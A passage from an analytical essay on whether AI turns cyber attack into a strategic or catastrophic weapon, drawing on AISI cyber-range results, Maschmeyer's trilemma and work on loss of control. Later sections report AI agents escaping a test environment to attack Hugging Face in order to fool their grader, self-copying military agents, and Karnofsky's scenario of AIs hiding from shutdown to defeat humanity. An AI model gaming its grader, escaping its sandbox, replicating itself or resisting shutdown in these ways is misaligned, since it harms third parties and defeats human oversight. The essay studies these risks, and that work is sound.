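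Speed, intensity and control determine how well such an operation works. Speed is how soon the operation produces an effect after work on it begins. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets reached. Control is the attacker's command over the system it has entered and over what follows. Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, improving one of these weakens the other two, and that an attacker can maximise at most two. Hurrying leaves less time to study the target, so the hackers make more mistakes and are easier to catch. Reaching more systems gives more victims a chance to notice. Careful operations are slow. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took about five years to develop.

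His study of five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 includes a blackout in Kyiv that shows the trade-off. Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, had already cut power in western Ukraine in 2015. It spent another 12 months, for a total of 31, preparing a more ambitious attack. The new software could in theory have permanently damaged equipment and caused outages lasting a few days at several sites.

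Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, the malware shut down a substation near Kyiv and cut about 200 megawatts, enough by Maschmeyer's estimate for some 600,000 Ukrainian households. It then failed because the hackers had misunderstood how the equipment read addresses, so the equipment could not interpret the commands that followed. The grid company's staff switched to manual control and restored all the power in 75 minutes, while most of the city slept. The group had taken longer than in 2015 and aimed for a more severe effect, but the blackout was shorter.

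Maschmeyer chose Ukraine because the constraints should be weakest there. The attackers were skilled, spoke the language, knew the Soviet-era equipment and had years to practise. Even so, four of the five operations made a negligible difference to Russia's goals. The exception was NotPetya in 2017, a data-destroying program that measurably damaged Ukraine's economy but spread beyond its makers' control.

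Five operations by one country against another are a small sample, and the Kyiv case only partly supports the theory. The slow preparation fits, but the attack failed because of a mistake about addresses that a better-informed team would not have made. The trilemma predicts that mistakes become more likely as attackers attempt more, but it did not make this one inevitable. The repair was quick because the staff could still work the grid by hand, not because of the mistake.

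The former White House cyber official Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the theory ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that every cyber operation relies on secret exploitation and therefore faces the trade-off in any strategic setting. He added that operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal. If so, they are least useful in the crises where a state would most want to coerce. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option*, later distinguished three aims of subversion: manipulating a government, eroding its strength and overthrowing it. He found that cyber operations can achieve only erosion.

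### How often cyber operations have won a concession

In their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness counted only 5.7 percent of 192 cyber episodes between rival states, or about 11, as successes. Their study covered 2000 to 2014, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online. In a talk also titled *Cyber Strategy*, Valeriano (2018) said that disruption, espionage and degrading an enemy's systems all usually fail to produce political concessions.

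To count as a success, an operation had to compel the rival and lead to "an observable concession". That rule excludes quiet concessions, which may be the easiest kind to win. Libicki argued that leaders might yield more readily if the public never learned of the attack, since they could then present the policy change as their own idea.

The 192 episodes are also a poor denominator for a success rate. Comment Central's review of *Cyber Strategy* calls the finding misleading because states are mostly stealing secrets or spreading misinformation, not trying to compel anyone. The objection is strong. In a later version of the three scholars' data, 148 of 272 major operations were espionage. If the 192 had a similar mix and none of the spying won a concession, the success rate for the rest would be about one in eight, which is still low but more than twice the published figure.

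Even a corrected rate would describe small operations. The Cato Institute's summary of a later paper, which used data from 2000 to 2016, reports few aggressive attacks that sought a dramatic, decisive effect. The figures show that minor cyber operations rarely change what governments do. No state had cut the power to another's cities for a month, so the figures are not evidence of what would happen if one did.

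### What rests on skill and what rests on networks

Several of the sceptics' premises depend on a shortage of very good hackers. Libicki wrote in 2014 that numbers matter little in cyber war, while the skill of "the best of the best" matters a great deal. Sandworm spent much of its 31 months learning how substations work. The "use and lose" problem hurts only attackers who can't soon find another way in. Maschmeyer made one exception to his trilemma, for "unicorn" cases in which the hackers are exceptionally skilled and lucky. An AI agent that could learn an unfamiliar control system in days, and a thousand others at the same time, would weaken all of these premises. Sulmeyer bases his case on the shortage of such hackers.

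Other premises would hold against an attacker of any ability. Hackers can enter only through flaws or mistakes, and a utility can correct these or disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws before attackers find them. Libicki pointed out that an attacker can study a system's design and test its software and still not know how the real system will behave under attack. Hackers cannot stop engineers from closing a switch by hand, as long as the grid still has manual switches and people who know how to use them.

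The premise that damage is temporary rests on both the nature of computers and the limits of human attackers. Wiped computers are easier to replace than bombed turbines, whether a person or an AI wiped them. But Gartzke pictured a victim that repairs the damage and becomes more vigilant. A city that lost power six times in a month, each time through a different flaw, would suffer harm much closer to the durable kind he thought coercion required. Libicki expected serious flaws to run out before then. That expectation is about software, but he formed it when finding each flaw took an expert's time.

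Some scholars remain sceptical. Maschmeyer extended his argument in the book *Subversion*, which, according to Ewbank's (2025) review, holds that cyber operations are even more constrained than traditional covert methods. In 2025, James Fearon doubted that even very advanced AI would allow a cyber attack to disarm a nuclear power at the first attempt. His reasons concern the systems under attack, so they would still hold if hackers became more skilled. They apply much less to a town's water company, because an attacker could try to disable it repeatedly.

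## The case that AI makes cyber attack a strategic weapon

Sulmeyer agrees with the sceptics that states have almost always used cyber weapons tactically, though they have long called them strategic. He attributes this to the trouble attackers have had predicting what their operations would do, working within complicated classification systems (the secrecy rules on who may know about a weapon), and assembling enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents to affect all three constraints, but to ease the shortage of experts most.

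Unpredictable effects, secrecy and the need for expert labour have limited the military use of cyber attacks. The hackers who blacked out Kyiv in 2016 failed to predict how its equipment would respond. Officers can't plan a campaign around a weapon they aren't cleared to know about. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study of AI and cyber conflict by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and cites this as one reason cyber attacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

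AI bears most directly on expertise because a state can copy an agent but not a hacker. A better model doesn't change secrecy rules, which rest on law and habit, or who holds a clearance. Its effect on prediction probably falls somewhere in between. An agent can study control software much faster than a person can, but how a city's grid behaves after losing three substations also depends on the weather, the age of the equipment and the staff on duty, most of which an attacker can't see from outside.

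The evidence that AI can stand in for expertise is recent. In an earlier RAND study, people who attempted offensive cyber tasks got no statistically significant help from AI tools and almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the AI of April 2026 made these abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A major power has less use for novices, since it already employs some experts. It would need AI that could do its best team's work in a hundred places at once.

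### What a strategic cyber weapon would have to do

Writers use "strategic" loosely. The law and policy site Just Security applies it to the 2015 theft of security clearance files from the US government's personnel office, which exposed secrets but did not disrupt essential services such as water. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter definition, under which a strategic cyber weapon must have lasting effects on an opponent's vital interests and work quickly, widely and reliably enough to sway the opponent's government and shift the balance of power. Two of the paper's five contributors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for offensive cyber work.

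Bahrami and colleagues judge a weapon by its speed, intensity and control. Maschmeyer used the same three words for his subversive trilemma, but with different meanings.

| | Maschmeyer | Bahrami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time from the start of work to the effect | Time from the order to the effect, with access prepared beforehand |
| Intensity | Severity of the effect and number of targets | Ability to damage, at any distance, what a nation's security, economy or society depends on |
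| Control | Command over the system entered and over what follows | Ability to use the weapon repeatedly, and enough credibility to change other states' behaviour |

The new definitions are easier to meet in some respects. An attack that took 31 months to prepare counts as fast if it works within hours of the order. A program that spreads beyond its makers' command, as NotPetya did, could still count as controlled. So a weapon could be strategic in this sense and still face Maschmeyer's trade-off. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether AI will remove that trade-off or only ease it.

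Their main claim is that earlier cyber weapons fell short because of human limits rather than the nature of computer networks. A human team can study only a limited number of targets, sustain a limited number of operations, and replace lost access at a limited speed. An AI system that worked without pause might find new openings as quickly as defenders closed the old ones. That would largely solve Gartzke's "use and lose" problem and make Libicki's scheme of repeatedly making the lights flicker more practical. An AI system could also keep checking that its access still worked, which matters because a routine software update can lock an intruder out.

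Proponents conclude that AI will make cyber attack an effective means of coercion. They argue that it has failed to coerce because it has been unreliable, fragile and temporary, so an attack without those faults should succeed. But reliable harm doesn't always produce concessions, as Sarajevo's endurance under siege showed.

Bahrami and colleagues' own cases support this doubt. They found no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign that used AI. The nearest was a series of attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. One disabled about 80 percent of the country's petrol stations in October 2021, and another disabled about 70 percent in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences. The 2023 attack is good evidence against the view that a cyber weapon works only once, but they report no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. They also infer that AI played a role,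 partly because they think the attackers had to maintain more access than people could monitor. The 2021 attack predates today's AI agents, so it may show how much human experts could already do.

### What the tests have measured

Most public measurements of AI's cyber ability come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its simplest tests are self-contained puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent. OpenAI's scores on similar puzzles rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

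AISI also estimates how long a task a model can handle, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of task models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and came close to the limit of the test, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

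Twelve hours is far short of the thousands that CNAS says a sophisticated attack takes. If the 4.7-month doubling time held, models would need seven or eight more doublings, or about three years, to get from 12 hours to 2,000. This is a rough extrapolation from a trend that AISI warns is not a forecast. The actual time may well be shorter, because the newest models have improved faster than the trend and a state could divide the work among many agents.

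Other tests require a complete attack on a simulated network, or cyber range. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two ranges: a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind used to run power plants and factories. Models did better with more computing power, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over the company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not finish the industrial range, but AISI cautioned that this proved little about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. A newer version of the model soon completed the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

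The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a research company. AISI writes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that it gave this network stronger security and planted no route through it. It spent five months on the work and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. OpenAI already rates both Astra models "critical" for cyber ability under its safety framework, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

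The cost of AI attacks is relevant to Sulmeyer's argument about experts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, a trivial sum for a state.

### How a live system differs

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their goal than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's point that a real attacker would first have to get in, and then avoid or outpace any team that was watching.

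Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. AI models have already broken into outside systems by accident. Besides the Hugging Face breach, four versions of Claude did so, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

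A power or water company may be easier to break into than Zero Energy. Energy companies depend on old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, and operators often struggle to patch them. Causing lasting harm there is probably harder, because sites use different equipment and staff may be able to run it by hand, as they did in Kyiv. Zero Energy ends when the model gains administrator control of the research network, but an attacker who controlled a utility's computers would still have to cause a blackout and prolong it. AISI's industrial range comes closer to testing this, but success against a small, undefended simulation is weak evidence that anyone could keep a region without power for a month. None of these tests measures how long the damage would last.

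### What defenders gain

The same models can find flaws for the software's owners. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86 percent of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 percent a year earlier, according to Bahrami and colleagues. The systems also repaired 68 percent of the flaws. In Britain, two government pilots have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, ITPro reports.

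In 2025 CNAS judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, mainly by letting them watch large networks and respond quickly. It named three factors that could reverse this. The first is the rising cost of running the best models. A utility with 500 systems might not be able to afford to search them all thoroughly, while an attacker can spend the same money on the three that look weakest. The second is the automation of whole attacks, which would let a state attack at a pace that leaves people little chance to de-escalate. The third is the unreliability of AI. A hospital that lets an AI change its network risks shutting down its own wards, but an attacker indifferent to collateral damage can tolerate mistakes.

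Bahrami and colleagues also think that attackers have the advantage for now. They add that attackers can use AI without the compliance and purchasing rules that slow defenders in adopting it, especially in civilian infrastructure. They accept that the balance may shift.

Longer-term forecasts are more favourable to defenders. A 2026 RAND report by Zachary Burdette and others concludes that AI could help defenders overcome the problems of scale and speed that now favour attackers, though attackers would always keep some ability to get in, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts a long-term advantage for defenders, with openings for attackers in the short term.

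These forecasts don't really contradict Sulmeyer, since an attacker could exploit the short term. The RAND finding is also about the networks that armed forces use in battle, and an army can afford staff and software that a town's water company can't. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said in ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that whoever gets good AI first has a large but perishable advantage, whether they use it to repair their own systems or to get inside an opponent's. An advantage that will expire gives a state a reason to use it early, and this one may not last long, since the NCSC expects freely downloadable models to match the Astra models' cyber ability during 2027.

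Much of the remedy is ordinary maintenance. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC expects such an attack in that time. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years and that attackers can now find on a much larger scale. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours and take offline any old equipment they can't patch or monitor. A software company can do this fairly easily, but a water company whose pumps depend on old equipment may wait years for the money to replace it, so some of the services people need most could be among the slowest to benefit from AI defence.

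### From compelling a government to ruining a country

Sulmeyer discusses cyber weapons as instruments of statecraft, and Bahrami and colleagues are concerned with the power to "compel state behavior". Neither argues that a state would want to ruin its opponent. But an attacker that can keep a country's power off until its government gives in can also keep it off if the government never does, using much the same agents and access. The outcome depends on whether the attacker stops and whether the damage then ends.

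Bahrami and colleagues are less careful about the damage. They argue that AI could make it effectively permanent, for instance by corrupting the backups a victim would restore from, or by causing faults faster than engineers can repair them. By Mueller's inequality, permanence makes a weapon worse for coercion. An attacker has more leverage over a grid it is holding down and could release tomorrow than over one it has bombed. If it has wrecked the transformers, which by their figures take 18 months to three years to replace, it can no longer offer to restore power in exchange for concessions. The argument for permanent damage therefore supports the claim that AI makes destruction easier, but it weakens their case for coercion.

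Causing a country's collapse would take far more than any test has shown. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London told the syndicates in its insurance market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies, warning that such losses could exceed what the market could absorb. But a loss that could bankrupt insurers may be much smaller than one that would leave a country unable to feed itself.

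A successful attack would also make retaliation more dangerous. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first because competitors' non-nuclear weapons could do "strategic-level damage". An attacker that came close to causing collapse might therefore face a nuclear response.

Sulmeyer's point that AI eases some constraints more than others matters most for accidental collapse. If AI supplies far more expertise but only slightly better predictions, a state could attack a hundred utilities while understanding the effects little better than when it attacked one. Past errors have mostly made attacks weaker, but NotPetya was an exception. A state that expected many of its attacks to fail might launch more than it needed. If most of them worked, the failures could compound one another, since hospital generators need fuel deliveries and fuel pumps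 need electricity. An attacker that intended three days of disruption might cause three weeks of it, and Bahrami and colleagues' definition of control does not require the attacker to be able to call the attack off.

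## The case that an attack could aim at collapse or end in it

An attacker that wants something from its victim has reason to stop short of destruction if it can halt the attack once its demands are met. But some attackers might want only destruction. A state might build a weapon it can't recall, and an AI system might attack in pursuit of a goal no government gave it. The danger in each case depends on why the attack would go as far as collapse, whether the attacker could take it that far, and what could stop it.

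### Attackers who want ruin

The best-known modern group with something like this motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a war that would end the existing world and taught that his followers would survive it. By the mid-1990s the sect had around 10,000 members in Japan, a larger following in Russia, and probably hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. It recruited science graduates and put them to work on chemical and biological weapons.

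On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had planned to make sarin by the tonne, but its factory never worked as intended, and its years of work on biological weapons caused no known deaths. The subway attack killed about one Japanese person in ten million, while McNamara's threshold for a destroyed society was at least one in five.

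Aum's motives were also more mixed than its prophecies suggest. The leaders expected police raids and attacked the subway partly to disrupt them. Five years earlier, the sect had tried to win power in a parliamentary election, and all its candidates lost. If even Aum spent much of its time on ordinary goals like these, attackers who want only ruin are probably very rare. But a group with mixed motives can still do enormous harm, and Aum was trying to make weapons of mass destruction while it pursued these other goals.

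Aum had money, recruits and the will to kill, but it lacked competence, which AI might supply. AI can give advice on making a chemical or biological weapon, but people still have to obtain the materials and do the physical work without attracting the police. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that after the cyber risks of the newest models, "biological risks may soon follow". That September his company announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyber attacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). Some people are evidently trying, but the blocked attempts don't show how much further a modern Aum would get with AI.

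The gap narrows faster in cyber attack, because AI can do the work itself and needs no factory. By April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues had found that AI put offensive skills within reach of novices. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, notes in its newsletter that many small plants treat wastewater in the United States. Each serves too few people to be worth a human hacker's effort, but AI could attack large numbers of them in parallel. A group seeking collapse would still have to keep hundreds of plants out of action while staff worked to restore them. The Center expects that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could do harm comparable with nuclear weapons and might be easier to acquire. But nuclear weapons also kill the engineers who would make the repairs, so the comparison holds only if a cyber attack causes damage faster than engineers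 can fix it.

AI companies can refuse to help attackers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyber attack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. But an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-backed hackers mostly use the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to the Center for AI Safety. It is less capable than its American rivals, but it costs less to run and is less likely to refuse. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects people to be able to download models as capable as today's best during 2027. A group like Aum would then not need any company's permission to use one.

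Nobody could end such an attack by meeting a demand. Japanese police stopped Aum by raiding its compounds two days after the subway attack and arresting Asahara that May. The police had buildings, chemical purchases and many participants to investigate. A few people with a downloaded model would leave far less evidence, and there would be fewer accomplices who might lose their nerve and inform. Arresting them might not stop agents they had already released.

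### Weapons that nobody can call off

A government could also lose control of its agents, and it would have far more money and skill to build them with. Dubber and Lazar think researchers have neglected this danger. Those in AI safety tend to link loss of control to a future superintelligence, while military ethicists concentrate on armed robots. Dubber and Lazar liken a robot that escapes its operators to an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software needs no such supplies and can copy itself.

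Dubber and Lazar argue that governments would build military agents to attack electricity, fuel and water services, because many already regard threats to those services as a source of leverage. Fear that a rival will do so first would push them to deploy the agents before testing them fully. An agent might then spread further than its makers intended, or break out while still in development. It might copy itself because copies help it to complete its task, or because its makers designed it to, so that it would be harder to remove. Copies and fragments on machines in many countries could replace the ones that defenders deleted, and the defenders could never be sure they had found the last. Dubber and Lazar think that eliminating such an agent might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

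In this account, the state wanted to threaten an opponent but lost the ability to withdraw the threat, so a collapse could follow even if nobody wanted one.

In 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They thought the technology was weakest in the last stage of an attack, when the agent decides for itself what to do with its access. The Astra models' success on AISI's hardest network in late 2026 makes that weakness look much smaller. Dubber and Lazar also conceded that a model split across hacked machines would run slowly and might be easier to notice, and they expected this approach to take a few more years of engineering. AISI's tests did not address that problem.

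Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile to work unsupervised by arguing that computer networks follow fixed rules, which makes them easier to interpret than a battlefield. NotPetya and an earlier program, WannaCry, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without being able to adapt. Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that a large model would be detected as it copied itself, pointing to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that companies failed to notice in time.

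These replies support the claim that a lost agent could survive, but they don't establish that it could cause a collapse. Dubber and Lazar use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of catastrophe, which covers events of low or unknown probability that inflict enormous losses. Posner's example at the lower end is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people but didn't cause any of the countries it struck to collapse. Dubber and Lazar also expect a lost agent to persist half-hidden and become active only occasionally. That might mean years of recurring blackouts, but utilities would have time between attacks to disconnect equipment and train staff to run it by hand.

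An AI agent that runs on hacked computers depends on the power grids it attacks. A worldwide blackout would shut down most of its copies. This dependence would not protect a single country, because copies elsewhere could keep attacking it.

### The cyber dead hand

Some governments might give up control deliberately. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a state could use military agents as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate without human input if an enemy killed the state's leaders or cut it off from cyberspace. The name comes from the Soviet nuclear system. Dubber and Lazar expect the idea to appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons but want to deter stronger enemies.

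A dead hand is an instrument of coercion until something sets it off, because its owner hopes that fear of it will prevent an attack. After that it can't coerce anyone, because the leaders who could have stated terms are dead or out of contact, and the agents would keep attacking no matter what the other side offered. Under McNamara's policy of assured destruction, by contrast, an American president could still have decided at the last moment not to retaliate.

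The owner could include a recall code, but an enemy might steal it or force a captured official to hand it over. Without one, surviving ministers who wanted peace couldn't stop their own weapon. A false alarm could also trigger the weapon, since a damaged undersea cable or a faulty software update might isolate a small country as thoroughly as an attack would. An enemy that wanted only to blind the government for three days while its troops took an island could set off the same response as one trying to destroy the whole country.

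A dead hand would also face Gartzke's "use and lose" problem, because its owner would have to prove that it works without showing enemies how to shut it out. An agent that could find new ways in by itself would avoid this problem, but the independence it needs would make it hard to control, so a more convincing dead hand would probably be less safe.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could simply ban these weapons. Cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect without ruining them. Code also leaks. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon adopted them. Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep such agents away from proxy groups and to build defences that can confuse or disable the agents. They also want utilities to keep equipment that staff can operate by hand. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025),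 in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. Unlike these other measures, manual control works even if nobody knows who built the agent or how to reach them.

### Agents that choose their own targets

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a target no human had chosen. They attacked it because they expected to find help there in fooling the system that graded them. According to the Center for AI Safety, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and none alerted a human. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls such behaviour "dangerous actions that no human directed".

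Agents like these gain nothing from destroying a victim or making it surrender. The agents in this case were pursuing a grade, and the harm to Hugging Face was incidental. Such an attack has no strategy of coercion behind it, so there is no reason to expect the attackers to stop if the victim gives something up. These agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, so people could stop them.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months before, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how far things had moved, not the probability of a takeover.

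In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) argued that a swarm of agents more capable than those in the incident, but equally willing to act against their makers' intentions, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of computers under an intruder's control). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to keep growing if AI became more powerful without adequate guardrails.

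The warning is the judgement of one executive, Amodei. The Los Angeles Times notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype, though this one came with a proposal that his own industry slow down. Even $900 billion of damage would be less than 1 percent of a year's world output, so the initial harm he describes is far short of collapse. A botnet needs working computers, so a swarm that had seized the internet would have reason to keep it running, at least until it could manage without it. People would first experience its control as an occupation. The period Amodei warns about runs from March to September 2027. In November 2026 he wrote that the right choices by developers and governments could make AI's risks "very small".

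### Destroying, subduing or bargaining with people

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a narrow goal. An AI system with longer-term goals might see people as an obstacle, because they could switch it off. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early account of how AI systems might defeat humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. His essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, appeared on his blog Cold Takes in 2022 and set aside the question of whether AI systems would want to do this.

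Karnofsky imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do working remotely at a computer, but he didn't assume it would be superintelligent. Training it would take about 10^30 calculations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 calculations a second. The computers that trained it could therefore run it for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply. The inputs are very uncertain, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, there would still be 30 million copies.

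People could still try to unplug the servers. Karnofsky expected the AIs to look for somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps by recruiting people to rent property for them or by disguising their activity on a company's servers as ordinary work. From there they could build up weapons and allies until governments hesitated to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. The AIs would then be deterring people, and both sides might have reason to bargain.

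He did not expect the standoff to last. He compared the AIs to a population that avoids doomed uprisings and waits until it can win. If so, good behaviour by a weak AI would be poor evidence of how it would behave once stronger. He also doubted that competing companies and governments would keep one another's AIs in check, since the AIs might cooperate against people. This is the most debatable step in his argument, because AI systems with different makers and goals might have as much trouble trusting each other as states do.

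RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined the worst outcome in more detail. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They looked for exceptions in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, and did not consider whether it would try.

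RAND researchers judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves. They expected ordinary global warming to leave habitable places near the poles, but thought an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable by secretly organising the manufacture of much stronger greenhouse gases.

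Vermeer concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as its objective and gain control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to hide what it was doing for long enough and persuade people to help. It would have to keep operating without people so that it could hunt down survivors after society collapsed. He thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

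The conclusion is reassuring about extinction but much less so about collapse, which the team excluded as too low a bar. A full nuclear exchange would ruin many countries even if scattered survivors rebuilt. An AI could cause a collapse without outliving its victims, so Vermeer's last condition wouldn't apply. The three cases don't include a long attack on power and water. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's view that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and decision-making power.

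Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND concentrated on the wrong stage. The paper argues that killing a population is easy for anyone who already controls it, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI in control would have no need to hurry. If so, an AI would gain most by subduing people first, and would decide afterwards whether to keep them alive.

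An AI's reason to keep people alive would depend on what it still needed them for. At present it would need them for nearly everything, because people generate its electricity, make its chips and replace its broken servers. An AI that collapsed the society housing its computers would soon stop working, so it has a stronger reason for restraint than an invader has for sparing a port it wants to use. It could get more by threatening people or offering them something, such as new medicines in exchange for a promise not to shut it down. This reason for restraint would weaken as robots took over the maintenance. An AI that could look after itself would lose little by destroying people, and might fear that they would build a rival.

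Bargaining would be hard even while both sides needed it. People would have to believe that the AI would keep its word after it became stronger, and the AI would have to believe that people wouldn't switch it off at the first opportunity. A swarm of thousands of agents might have no member that could make promises for the rest. Karnofsky thought a compromise that respected any rights AIs might have would be good, but he didn't expect one from AIs able to defeat people entirely.

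Shutting such a system down would be easiest early, while it still ran on a few known computers. But the evidence against the AI would be weakest then, and the hospitals and companies relying on it would have good reason to object. To act that early, governments would need to have decided beforehand who could order a shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also made an advance response plan a priority.

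## What the bombing of cities did to Germany and Japan

No state has yet used cyber attacks to hurt a whole society until its government gave in. Air forces have tried to do this with bombs, and their campaigns against Germany and Japan in the Second World War are the largest and best-documented attempts.

*Collections* (2022), on the historian's blog ACOUP, traces the theory behind these campaigns to a desperate wish to avoid another stalemate like that in the trenches of the First World War. The Italian general Giulio Douhet proposed a way around the trenches in *The Command of the Air* (1921). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the book drew little notice until 1926, when a more strident edition angered army and navy officers by calling their forces obsolete.

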